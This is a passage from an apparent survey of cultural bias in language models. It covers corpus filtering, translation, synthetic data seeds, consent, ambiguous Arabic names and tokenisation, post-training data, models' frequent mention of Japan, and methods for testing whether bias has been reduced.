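The third row shows that translating the captions of images the filter had already chosen made results worse, so the benefit came from the different images that the filter let through. Developers of language models also use filters that may favour English or standard varieties. Translating documents only for the filter, then training on the original text, might help there.

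The two studies got different results on ImageNet, probably because they had different amounts of English data. Nguyen and colleagues' English-only dataset had just 16 million pairs after filtering, so more images from anywhere helped. Pouget and colleagues had a much larger collection, and using more global data meant training less on the Western images that ImageNet tests.

In both studies, the text from around the world already existed, and developers had been discarding it. For a culture with only 0.1 billion tokens, translation produces a second version of the same texts, which is closer to training on them again than to adding new information. Translation helps more when other people have written about the culture, for example in German letters and field notes held by a museum abroad, though most of the added text will still be by outsiders.

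### Synthetic text and knowledge bases

Developers can also have a model write the missing text. A model asked for stories about Bolivian weddings will fall back on its defaults wherever it lacks knowledge, so researchers usually give it seeds, which are short pieces of cultural information to write about. The seeds can come from surveys, websites or people.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Mining*, select seeds from Wikipedia without human judgement:

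1. A program removes entries such as dates and measurements, then keeps coherent articles that are typical of their topic.
2. A multilingual model converts each article's title and first paragraph into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The program groups similar articles from all the languages. It keeps a group if it contains at least five articles and more than 80% of them are in one language.
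4. A large language model receives the most central terms in each group and writes questions and answers about them.

Articles about mathematics end up in groups that mix languages because every language has similar ones. Chinese articles related to *jianghu*, a social and moral order associated with ancient China, form a group of their own, and the method treats this isolation as a sign of cultural content.

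Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 50,000 examples produced this way. Its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 40.8% on CulturalBench-Hard, a set of 1,228 true-or-false questions, and from 77.1% to 80.9% on BLEnD. With a larger model, they tested whether the choice of seeds mattered:

| Seeds for Qwen3-32B's training examples | CulturalBench-Hard | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 44.6% | 82.6% |
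| Random Wikipedia entries | 43.3% | 81.1% |
| Entries that passed only the quality filter | 44.8% | 83.4% |
| C-Mining | 47.0% | 85.8% |

Random seeds lowered both scores but raised the scores on two other cultural tests. Evidently, a large amount of synthetic text does not necessarily help.

The rule in the third step has the same weakness as language balancing. It uses dominance by one language as a sign of culture, so it can find topics peculiar to Spanish but can't separate Mexico's from Spain's. It could also miss traditions shared by speakers of different languages. Diwali has articles in Hindi, Tamil, Nepali and many other languages, so a group about it might well fail the 80% test. The experts who rated the seeds covered only English, German, Japanese, Chinese, French and Spanish, none of which is short of text.

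Wikipedia's coverage is also selective. McMillan-Major, De Toni and Talat (2024) cite earlier work that found strong gender, racial and geographic biases in its topics and contributors. A custom without a Wikipedia article can't become a seed, however good the selection method is.

C-Mining finds seeds cheaply. Zeng and colleagues estimate that finding them among a million entries costs about $11, compared with $1,750 for a commercial language model and more than $50,000 for human workers. These figures leave out the cost of having a 235-billion-parameter model write the examples and having people from each culture check them.

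Seeds from social media may capture everyday customs that Wikipedia leaves out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built *CultureBank*, a collection of about 23,000 short descriptions of cultural behaviour, from TikTok and Reddit posts. Their software picked out comments about culture, extracted who does what in which situation, grouped similar comments and summarised each group. It also recorded what proportion of the comments agreed, which is useful because members of a culture often disagree. For example, some South Africans complained about having to work out prices and taxes separately, while others saw no problem.

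The selection of comments limits which customs the collection includes. Shi and colleagues gathered 720,000 English TikTok comments under the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". These hashtags attract travellers and migrants, who notice what surprises them, such as an American's electricity bill in France. Customs that nobody finds surprising are less likely to appear, and people who don't comment in English can't contribute. The software also discarded any group of fewer than five comments. This is a sensible protection against errors, but it removes customs from countries that few commenters know.

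Shi and colleagues checked 200 descriptions by hand. About 93% of those from TikTok matched something else on the internet, but this doesn't show that they were true, since a popular stereotype would also match. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, training on *CultureBank* raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on CulturalBench-Hard to 40.1%, only eight fewer correct answers than with C-Mining. On BLEnD, it raised the score by just 0.6 points, compared with 3.8 for C-Mining.

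Both collections are more suitable for post-training than for filling the shortage in the opening example. A developer could generate 2.4 billion tokens from a few thousand seeds, but most of the text would reword the seeds or come from the writing model's existing knowledge.

### Consent, payment and refusal

When a community has little text online, collecting more usually means asking its members for text they chose not to publish or never thought of publishing. *Gobernanza de datos en la era de la inteligencia artificial* (Giandana Gigena, 2026) criticizes developers for gathering web data without compensating the communities that look after it. Developers should settle consent and payment before they collect anything, because removing a text's influence from a trained model is much harder than leaving the text out.

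Permission to use a text should sometimes come from people other than its legal owner. A university library may hold the copyright in recordings of a village's funeral songs, while the singers' families regard some of the songs as unsuitable for outsiders. A licence from the library makes the use legal but doesn't give the families a say. Shi and colleagues obtained comments through TikTok's official research service and removed personal information, which protects the commenters' privacy, but TikTok's permission doesn't mean the commenters agreed to this use.

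Payment also affects which text a developer gets. Volunteers need free time and an internet connection, so unpaid projects will tend to attract wealthier, urban members of a community. Small newspapers may refuse to give away their archives, while governments often want their publications read. Some independent publishers already block web crawlers, and Li and colleagues partly attribute the growing share of government-controlled outlets to this. Payment might bring some of these publishers back.

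Some communities will refuse to share their texts at any price, and a target share for each culture gives developers a reason to get similar text without their consent. Using a model to imitate ceremonial stories that a community declined to share would disregard its decision and fill the corpus with invented stories. The developer should instead leave that culture with a smaller share and state the gap in the model's documentation, so that nobody mistakes the model's answers about the culture for well-informed ones.

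## Causes of cultural bias that sampling does not reach

A model could still serve some cultures worse than others even if its developer found enough text for every cultural group, balanced the groups and marked each text with its origin. In some languages, local names are harder for a model to recognise than foreign ones. Post-training can change how a model uses what it has learned, and a model that can describe a hundred countries may still take most of its examples from two or three.

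### Names that are also ordinary words

Makloube is a Levantine dish that cooks turn upside down to serve, and its Arabic name is also the ordinary word for "flipped". *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) describes a model that found the dish in an English sentence but missed it in the same sentence in Arabic. With lasagna in place of makloube, the model found the dish in both languages.

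To see how common this is, they collected 58,086 names associated with Arab or Western culture, each in Arabic and English. They put the names into posts from the social network X, translated the posts into English, and had models pick out the name. The table shows how often Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was right.

| Type of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
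|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Authors | 92.6% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 99.2% |

The model did 14.9 points better on Western location names than on Arab ones when tested in Arabic, but only 1.3 points better in English. However, the Western advantage was large for only three types of name, and the model recognised Arab drinks and authors better than Western ones.

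A shortage of Arabic text can't fully explain the gap for locations. ARBERT, an older model trained only on Arabic, had a gap of almost 29 points on a similar task. AceGPT v2, a Llama 3 model with extra Arabic training, scored 9 points higher on Arab than on Western food, but 11 points lower on Arab than on Western locations.

Naous and Xu also counted how often each name occurs in the Arabic part of mC4. Models did best on names that occur between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. They did badly on some very rare names and on names that occur more than a million times. Many of the very frequent names are also ordinary words, so most of their occurrences don't refer to the place or dish.

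The researchers tested this explanation on the 100 most frequent locations in each Arab country, using a dictionary to find names with other meanings. Models with about 70 billion parameters recognised barely 70% of the ambiguous names, compared with nearly 90% of the others. Llama 3.3 did best on places in the Comoros, whose names mostly come from Comorian and have no other meaning in Arabic. Western place names have the same advantage, because Arabic writers spell out their sounds and the result is rarely an Arabic word. Exceptions include "Ben", which in Arabic letters can also mean "son of" or ground coffee.

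English writers also distinguish the name Mark from the word "mark" with a capital letter, which Arabic lacks. Capitals explain only part of the difference, because even when the researchers ignored them, common English names appeared much less often as verbs or adjectives than common Arabic names did.

Arab names can also share spellings with words in other languages written in Arabic script. Ouezzane, a Moroccan town, is spelled the same as the Farsi word for "weight", and a multilingual model learns from both languages. Models were worse at recognising Arab locations and foods whose spellings occurred more often in Farsi, Urdu, Kurdish, Tajik and Pashto. This evidence is weaker, because a spelling that is common in Farsi may also be an ordinary word in Arabic. If shared spellings across languages are the cause, giving Farsi and Urdu larger shares of the corpus could make some Arab names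 slightly harder to recognise.

### How tokenisation adds to the ambiguity

Tokenisation, in which software splits text into tokens, can make an ambiguous name harder to recognise:

1. The software starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often into a new token.
2. It stops when it reaches a number of tokens that the developers chose. By then, common words are single tokens, while rarer words remain in several pieces.
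3. The Arabic word for "flipped" may be common enough to become one token. The model then starts from the same list of numbers whether the sentence is about a car or a dinner.
4. Training adjusts that list mostly on sentences about flipped things, so the model has to recognise the dish entirely from the surrounding words.
5. Lasagna is a rarer word in Arabic and may stay in pieces, but in that order the pieces nearly always mean the pasta dish.

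Naous and Xu found that models did worst on Arab location names that were single tokens, especially ambiguous ones, and better on names split into several tokens. Models with a medium number of Arabic tokens in their vocabularies did best on single-token names, and those with very large Arabic vocabularies did much worse.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of tokenisation because single-token names are also the most frequent ones, and the models differ in size, design and training text. A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice on the same text, once with a small Arabic vocabulary and once with a large one.

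Sampling more Arabic doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word means "flipped" in 95% of its occurrences and refers to the dish in 5%. Doubling the share of Arabic doubles both counts, so the ratio stays at 19 to 1. Giving more weight to Syrian text wouldn't change the ratio much, since Syrians also use the word for things that are upside down.

Recipes, menus and local news use ambiguous words as names, so adding them to the training data would change the ratio of name uses to other uses. Developers could also try different vocabulary sizes and check how well the model recognises local names with each. Equalising the number of tokens across translations, as Bergmanis and colleagues did, could require a larger Arabic vocabulary and so turn more ambiguous words into single tokens.

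Translating Arabic questions into English first does not avoid the ambiguity, even though models recognise the names very well in English. The translation software has to resolve it instead, and if it translates the dish's name as "flipped", the question that reaches the model no longer mentions the dish.

Naous and Xu tested only Arabic, and mainly whether models recognise names and choose fitting ones, so their results can't show that ambiguity explains every cultural bias. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for Asian languages that could help show whether local names cause similar problems in those languages.

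### How much culture post-training data contains

The audit by Sahu and colleagues also covered post-training datasets of sample requests and answers (instruction data), rankings of alternative answers (preference data), and worked solutions to problems (reasoning data).

| Stage | Dataset | Texts or prompts with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Instruction training | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% |
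| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Reasoning training | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The share of cultural prompts rises between instruction and preference data, although Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from stage to stage. The number of cultural prompts falls from about 182,000 to 11,000, but only because the preference dataset, UltraFeedback, is much smaller. Cultural content drops steeply after pretraining and is almost absent from reasoning data, with no steady trend in between.

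The datasets also come from different organisations, so they do not form the training history of one model. The researchers labelled whole web pages in the pretraining data but only the prompts in the post-training data. A long page is more likely to mention something cultural than a short prompt. Labelling only the prompts can also miss cultural assumptions in the answers, such as when someone asks for help planning a wedding and the sample answer describes a white dress and a best man.

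Much of the drop comes from a difference in subject matter. Mathematics makes up 89% of the OpenThoughts prompts and 42% of those in Dolci, but less than 0.1% of the CulturaX sample. If each subject in Dolci had the same share of cultural content as it has in CulturaX, about 35% of Dolci's prompts would be cultural. The actual share is 12%, so Dolci, at least in its prompts, also has less cultural content than CulturaX on the same subjects.

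Post-training data is better compared with what people ask models than with the web, which it doesn't need to resemble. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 24% of prompts in ShareLM, a collection of conversations that users donated. Cultural requests therefore seem about twice as common in use as in Dolci, though people who donate conversations may not be typical users. In a survey of 81 people from several countries, respondents most wanted better cultural awareness in creative writing, translation, and emails and messages.

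A low share of cultural examples in post-training data doesn't prove that post-training causes bias. A model might keep what it learned in pretraining even if it is later trained only on equations, and Sahu and colleagues note that nobody knows how much it forgets. Researchers have observed that behaviour changes after post-training, but not always in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after instruction training on situations where a person's preferences conflict with cultural norms. Llama moved furthest towards allowing the preference and Qwen moved slightly the same way, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the norm.

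### Choosing better post-training data

Earlier attempts to reduce bias by adding cultural examples show that the choice of examples matters. Training a finished model only on the cultural part of a general dataset hardly helped, while marking the examples gave mixed results. Adding examples can also replace one bias with another. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) measured how many different options appear among answers to cultural questions. People scored 3.61, while models scored just over 2 before cultural training and close to 1 afterwards. In one case, the trained models' answers clustered on an option that only 39% of people had chosen.

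As in the school calendar example, the less common answers disappear. A model trained this way can score higher on a test that rewards the majority's answer while representing the country's people less well. Developers would need examples that show disagreement within a culture, and should check the spread of answers as well as the most common one.

*The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* looked for measurable features that could identify useful post-training data before training. For 9 to 13 datasets in each of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, the researchers measured, among other things, how varied the vocabulary was, how often phrases repeated and how similar the examples were in meaning. They combined these measurements into three scores per language, then trained versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek on each dataset.

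One score, which mainly reflects similarity of meaning, correlated at 0.85 with Llama's results on a test of Arabic cultural knowledge. The corresponding score for Japanese correlated at −0.68 with Mistral's results on another knowledge test. With so few datasets and so many combinations of models and tests, some strong correlations would appear by chance.

The researchers therefore trained models on examples with high or low scores and compared them with models trained on equally many random examples. For each score and language, they ran 15 comparisons with high-scoring examples and 15 with low-scoring ones. Models trained on Japanese examples with high scores for similarity of meaning did better than those trained on random examples in 8 comparisons and worse in 1. In Arabic, a different score seemed most useful, but models trained on either end of its range did better than those trained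 on random examples in about half the comparisons or more (9 of 15 for high scores and 8 of 15 for low). If both ends help, a developer can't use the score to decide which examples to choose.

One selection from a Chinese dataset gave Llama its largest gain in Chinese and Mistral its largest loss. A developer can use such measurements to decide which selections to try first, but still has to train the intended model on those selections and test it.

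The data so far support a few modest steps. Developers can raise the share of cultural examples to at least the level found in real requests. This includes medical questions, since only 6% of Dolci's medical prompts have cultural content. Developers can also have people from many cultures write and rate the answers. Testing the model before and after each training stage would show whether a loss came from the corpus or from later training.

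### Which countries models mention

A model can contain detailed information about many cultures and still mention only a few when a question leaves the choice open. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested eight models from different companies on 31,680 questions in 24 languages. The questions covered 66 topics, from festivals to labour law, and none named a country. Another model recorded which countries each answer mentioned, and a manual check of 264 answers found it about 95% accurate.

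On average, 66% of the answers mentioned a country where the question's language is official. The table shows this share for several languages, along with the shares for Japan and the United States. An answer can count in more than one column.

| Language | Countries where it is official | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 27% | 19% |
| Russian | 36% | 13% | 6% |
| Chinese | 48% | 20% | 14% |
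| Korean | 59% | 10% | 12% |
| Spanish | 66% | 8% | 6% |
| Swahili | 78% | 2% | 4% |
| Assamese | 83% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Among countries not tied to the question's language, Japan came first, with 5.5% of answers on average. The United States followed with 3.9%, India with 1.9%, China with 1.6% and France with 1.4%. In English, the models mentioned Japan more often than the United States.

Japan leads in fewer languages than the study's title suggests. Of the 22 languages in which both Japan and the United States are foreign, each country leads in 11. Japan leads on average because it is far ahead in a few large languages, such as Chinese and Russian. The United States leads in Swahili, Amharic and Hausa, although the models rarely mention either country in those languages.

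The amount of text in a country's language doesn't explain the ranking. German makes up 6.0% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and Japanese 5.2%, yet the models mentioned Germany only about a sixth as often as Japan. Perhaps writers in other languages often use Japan as an example of a distinctive culture, but the study didn't test this.

### When the preference for Japan appears

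Fernandez de Landa and colleagues traced the preference through the training of OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish versions from different stages. The table shows how many answers to 1,320 English questions mention Japan and the United States. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, trains the model on sample answers.

| Model | Country | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
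|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |
| | United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| | United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
| | United States | 216 | 390 | 368 |

The largest changes came with supervised fine-tuning. Eight other models changed similarly between pretraining and their final versions. On average, mentions of Japan rose from 148 to 341, and mentions of India fell from 146 to 92. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the fine-tuning data.

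Pretrained models often fail to answer questions, which makes them harder to compare directly with fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 gave no usable country in 608 cases. But among the questions it did answer, mentions of Japan rose from 5% to 32% after fine-tuning, so the missing answers can't explain the rise. However, the tests were only in English.

It is less clear that the fine-tuning data put Japan there. Sahu and colleagues found that India was the most common place in the cultural prompts of Dolci, OLMo 3's post-training dataset. If the model copied those proportions, India should have gained most. Japan might be more common in Dolci's sample answers, which the researchers didn't label.

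Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that fine-tuning mostly reveals and strengthens preferences from pretraining. They trained a Llama model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects, then asked it for metaphors on five topics. For four of the five, it already favoured one image, such as a river for time. Adding one example with the favoured image raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. But after one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. Changing that took five to seven copies of the sandwich example.

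If the same is true of countries, fine-tuning should strengthen whichever country already leads. The smaller OLMo 2 model fits this prediction, since the United States led before fine-tuning and gained the most. OLMo 3 doesn't, because Japan went from far behind the United States to far ahead of it. Fine-tuning may affect metaphors and countries differently, or the pretrained model may already have preferred Japan in a way the test's format didn't bring out. OLMo's training data are public, so researchers could settle much of this by removing the answers about Japan and repeating the fine-tuning.

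### Is the bias Western?

These results suggest that cultural bias in models favours a few prominent countries rather than simply the West. Japan appeared most often, and India and China appeared more often than Britain or Germany. Egypt, the only African country among the twelve in the study's detailed tables, appeared in about 0.5% of answers.

American and Western defaults still appear in other tasks. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models often give the American answer to questions about laws and emergency numbers. The bias seems to depend on the task, because a model asked about the drinking age has to pick one country's rule, while a model asked about festivals can pick an interesting example. GPT-4o's default food suggestions to Indian and American writers were pizza and sushi, so even those weren't entirely Western.

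The choice of test also affects what researchers find. A test that offers one Arab and one Western name can reveal a preference for the Western name, but not a preference for Japan.

Balancing languages might reduce one part of the problem, which is that models mention fewer places in languages with less web text. The number of different places ranged from 38 on average in Amharic to 157 in English, and its rank correlation with the amount of text was 0.84. But large languages also tend to have speakers in more countries, so the extra text may not be the cause. Mentioning more places also doesn't ensure even coverage. The eight pairs of models mentioned more places after post-training (149 on average, up from 116) but concentrated more on Japan and the United States.

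Developers can make the examples more varied by writing sample answers that draw on many countries. Fortier and colleagues' results suggest that one example per topic won't shift a strong preference. Developers can then count how often each country appears in the model's answers after each stage of training. Equal mentions for every country would be a poor target, because someone who asks about weddings in Swahili probably wants to read about East Africa.

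## Testing whether cultural bias has been reduced

Suppose two cultures share one language and two others share a second, and a model answers questions about each culture in its language. In the first language, it gets 70% right for both cultures. In the second, it gets 90% right for one culture and 50% for the other. Each language averages 70%, but the two cultures that share the second language are 40 points apart. A developer who reports one score per language would think the model serves all four cultures equally well.

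The table compares this model with three possible successors. All the numbers are invented percentages.

| Model | First language | Second language | Average | Worst group | Largest gap within a language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 and 70 | 90 and 50 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| More text in the second language | 70 and 70 | 94 and 54 | 72 | 54 | 40 |
| More text from the weaker culture | 70 and 70 | 86 and 62 | 72 | 62 | 24 |
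| Less text from the stronger culture | 70 and 70 | 60 and 50 | 62.5 | 50 | 10 |

Adding text in the second language raises the average to 72% but does not change the gap. Adding text from the culture on which the model scores lower gives the same average but narrows the gap to 24 points. The model with the smallest gap got worse for one culture and did not improve for any other. Developers should therefore report every group's score, the worst group's score and the gap within each language, before and after they change the corpus.

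### Gaps that come from the test

Small tests exaggerate gaps between groups. Suppose a test has 100 questions about each of 20 countries, and a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. The standard error of each country's score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. On average, the lowest score will be about 61% and the highest will be about 17 points above it, even though the model is equally likely to be right about every country. With 1,000 questions per country, the expected gap falls to about 5 points. Developers with small tests can use half the questions to identify the lowest-scoring group and the other half to measure its score.

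Questions about one culture may also be harder than questions about another. Testing the old and new models on the same questions largely avoids this problem, because a hard question about Bolivia, for example, is hard for both models.

Percentages can still mislead when scores are close to 100%. *The Masked Advantage* instead estimates ability with a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is

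P = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ)),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Suppose all the questions are equally difficult and a model's ability rises by the same amount for both cultures in the second language. If that takes the weaker culture from 50% to 60%, it takes the stronger one from 90% to only 93%. The gap in percentages shrinks from 40 points to 33, while the gap in ability stays the same.

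### Crossing language with culture

A low score on Chinese questions about China could mean that a model reads Chinese badly or that it knows little about China. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, separated the two by asking about each culture in more than one language. They adapted everyday questions from BLEnD, such as the age at which children start preschool, and used 500 questions for each pairing of language and culture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got these scores:

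| Language of the questions | About the United States | About China |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 70 |
| Chinese | 82 | 76 |

Switching from English to Chinese raised the score on questions about China by 6 points and lowered the score on questions about the United States by 1. The difference between these changes, 7 points, is an estimate of the benefit of asking about China in Chinese. *The Masked Advantage* makes the same kind of comparison between general and local questions.

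Eight models scored an average of 8.8 points higher on questions about China when asked in Chinese rather than English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia when asked in Indonesian. On questions about Iran, they scored 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English, which Ying and colleagues attribute to models having little or no Persian training text.

Asking questions in the local language didn't remove the models' advantage on American topics. In Spanish, seven of the eight models did better on questions about the United States than on questions about Spain. The gap was about 1 point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o but 15.6 points for the smaller Llama 3 model. This comparison is less reliable than the one between languages because it uses different questions, which may not be equally difficult even though they share templates.

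Ying and colleagues tested only one home country per language. Spain represented all Spanish-speaking countries, so the results could not show a gap between Spain and Argentina, which is a serious limit for anyone trying to balance cultures. A developer would need to test at least two countries for each shared language. If scores for Spain and Argentina both rise in Spanish but not in English, the model has probably become better at Spanish. If Argentina's score rises in both languages and Spain's doesn't, the model has probably learned more about Argentina.

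*The Masked Advantage* provides some evidence that a model's general performance in a language can improve without a larger benefit from using that language for local questions. Across its 13 languages, those with more resources had a smaller disadvantage against English on general questions (a correlation of 0.84). The extra benefit of using the local language for local questions showed no clear relation to resources (−0.30), though 13 languages are too few to rule out a modest one. The measure also leaves out knowledge that a model can use equally well in English, so a model may still learn about a language's speakers from more text in that language.

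### What translated tests measure

A translated question keeps its original subject. MMLU, an American test of academic knowledge, has a question about who votes in the United States. Translated into Yoruba, the question still tests knowledge of American elections. If developers choose a corpus by how well models trained on it score on such tests, they may favour text about the United States in every language.

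For *Global MMLU*, 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each of 57 subjects. They labelled questions that required local knowledge as culturally sensitive and the rest as culturally agnostic. They labelled 68% of the humanities questions as sensitive, compared with about 3% (30 of 950) in science, technology and mathematics.

The choice of subset affects how models rank. Compared with the ranking on the full sample, 14 models changed rank an average of 5.7 times per language when only the culturally sensitive questions counted, and 3.4 times when only the culturally agnostic ones did. Part of this difference is expected, because agnostic questions make up 72% of the full sample and so largely determine its ranking.

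Accuracy on the two subsets is also hard to compare. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions, probably because these come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, where models did well. In a smaller version with equal numbers of questions from each subset, models scored lower on the sensitive ones.

The agnostic questions are a useful check on language ability. If a new corpus raises Yoruba scores on them, the model has become better at answering in Yoruba, but it may not have learned more about Nigeria. The sensitive questions can't measure knowledge of Nigeria, because most of them concern Western culture. The American stereotype tests that Nie and colleagues translated have the same weakness. A developer needs questions that people in each country wrote or drew from local sources.

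### Knowledge, values and behaviour

Even locally written questions cover only part of cultural bias. Tests of knowledge, values and behaviour measure different things, so a model can do well on one kind and fail another.

| Kind of test | Typical task | What counts as success | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say when school starts in Argentina | The correct fact | Whether the model uses the fact when nobody asks for it |
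| Values | Predict how many people support something | Agreement with a survey of the population | Whether the model knows local facts and customs |
| Behaviour | Write about someone having dinner | Fitting, specific and varied details | Facts and opinions that the task doesn't bring up |

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found a large gap between models' knowledge of Igbo culture and their behaviour. GPT-4o mini got 93.2% of multiple-choice questions right, but high scores like this didn't carry over to open-ended answers. Poor command of Igbo is an unlikely explanation, because most models did about equally badly on cultural reasoning in English and in Igbo. Someone who wants help with an Igbo wedding speech needs the model to come up with the right customs, not just recognise them in a list of options.

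To measure behaviour, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, had seven models write short texts in 13 languages about food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport. A typical prompt asked for about 50 words on a person from China having dinner. Another model then picked out the dishes, and a program looked them up in Wikidata, a multilingual database that records where many of them come from. Zhao and colleagues scored four properties:

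- Granularity is higher for a named dish such as Peking duck than for "vegetables".
- Diversity counts the different items that the model mentions.
- Specificity is the share of items that belong to the country in the prompt.
- Consensus is the overlap between the items a model mentions in two languages.

None of these measures is enough by itself. If a model wrote that every fictional Chinese person ate Peking duck, in every language, it would score very well on granularity, specificity and consensus, but its diversity score would be 1.

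The models tended to show stronger cultural awareness when they wrote in English. Ying and colleagues found the opposite for Chinese and Indonesian, with models answering factual questions better in the local language. A model may answer questions about a dish correctly in Indonesian and still leave it out of a story. But the two studies used different models and languages, and Wikidata may have fewer names for dishes in some languages than in English, which would make the scores in those languages too low.

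Developers should choose tests according to what they changed. If they added Bolivian text, for example, they should first check whether the model knows more about Bolivia. If they labeled texts by origin, they should use something like the switching test in the MAPLE experiment, where a model must give each of two countries its own answer. If they changed post-training, they should test the model's free writing, because its choice of examples shows there.

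### Language ability and values

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked whether models that are better at a language also reflect its speakers' values better. They compared two families in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. One was Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The procedure had four steps:

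1. From the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, the researchers took questions with clear sides for and against, on subjects such as work, family and religion. They calculated the share of each population in favour.
2. They asked each model, in each language, to imagine surveying ten random people on the same topics. The prompts didn't name a country.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each imagined answer as for, against or neither, which gave the share in favour according to the model.
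4. They measured how closely the model's ranking of topics by support matched the population's. They called this correlation cultural alignment.

They then compared alignment with the models' average scores on language benchmarks. For Gemma, higher scores were associated with better alignment in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, the relation was positive in English (coefficient 0.11), negative in Dutch (−0.19), and too weak to distinguish from zero in Danish and Portuguese. Each family had only three models, so a single unusual model could change these results considerably.

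Self-consistency, meaning how similar a model's answers are when it gets the same topic again, predicted alignment more strongly, with a coefficient of 0.62. Some of this follows from how correlations work. As a rough rule,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(model's consistency × survey's consistency).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and the survey's consistency is 0.8. A model with a consistency of 0.2 has an observed correlation of 0.24, and one with a consistency of 0.8 has 0.48. Measured alignment doubles without any change in the underlying values. A developer who tests values before and after balancing a corpus should therefore ask each question many times and report consistency alongside alignment.

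Rystrøm and colleagues also checked, for each language, whether models matched American values better than the values of the places where people speak it natively. All six models did in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The local values for English came from several countries, so the English result is a gap between cultures that share a language. The Danish result is also a problem for language balancing, because Danish text, like Icelandic text, comes mostly from one small country.

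The highest alignment was only about 0.4. Correlations between the countries in the study were mostly 0.7 to 0.95, so another country's survey would usually predict Danish values better than any of the models did.

The study is limited evidence about today's models and about sampling. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and the AI judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was also one of the models tested. Prompts that don't name a country show a model's default, but they also treat language as a proxy for culture. Most importantly, Rystrøm and colleagues compared finished models with different abilities. They didn't vary how often Danish text appeared in any model's training, and a model's benchmark scores depend on its size and post-training as well as its corpus. The results show that language ability doesn't reliably come with cultural alignment, but they can't show what equal sampling would do.

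### Results for models of 2026

Models released in 2026 answer questions about most countries much more accurately than their predecessors did, but current results don't establish that gaps between cultures sharing a language have narrowed. The largest recent test, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), draws on more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, mainly from school, university, professional and licensing exams.

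The questions are grouped by how the answer depends on place. Some answers are the same everywhere, as in mathematics, and some vary by country, as with speed limits. Other questions ask for widely documented facts about a country, such as major historical events, or for facts found mainly in local sources, such as regional cooking. The table shows accuracy in the original languages, averaged over languages.

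| Model | Same everywhere | Varies by country | Widely documented | Mainly local sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 70.9% | 66.5% | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 65.2% | 57.2% | 68.5% | 46.9% |

Every model did worse on knowledge from local sources than on widely documented facts. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash made nearly twice as many errors on local knowledge. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on widely documented facts and 10.1 points on local knowledge, so the gap grew slightly, from 21.6 to 23.0 points. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into these types, and its labels matched human annotators' labels about four times out of five.

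Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing accuracy between countries, because each country's questions come from different exams. A higher score for Spain than for Bolivia might only mean that the Spanish exams were easier. They instead compared accuracy on the same questions in the original language and in English translation. Averaged over 22 models, using Chinese raised accuracy by 3.6 points on questions specific to mainland China but lowered it by 1.2 points on those specific to Hong Kong. The effect of using Spanish ranged from +2.3 points for Costa Rica to −4.4 for Panama, though Panama had only 40 questions. A single figure for Chinese or Spanish would hide these differences. For Portuguese, the effect didn't differ reliably between Brazil and Portugal.

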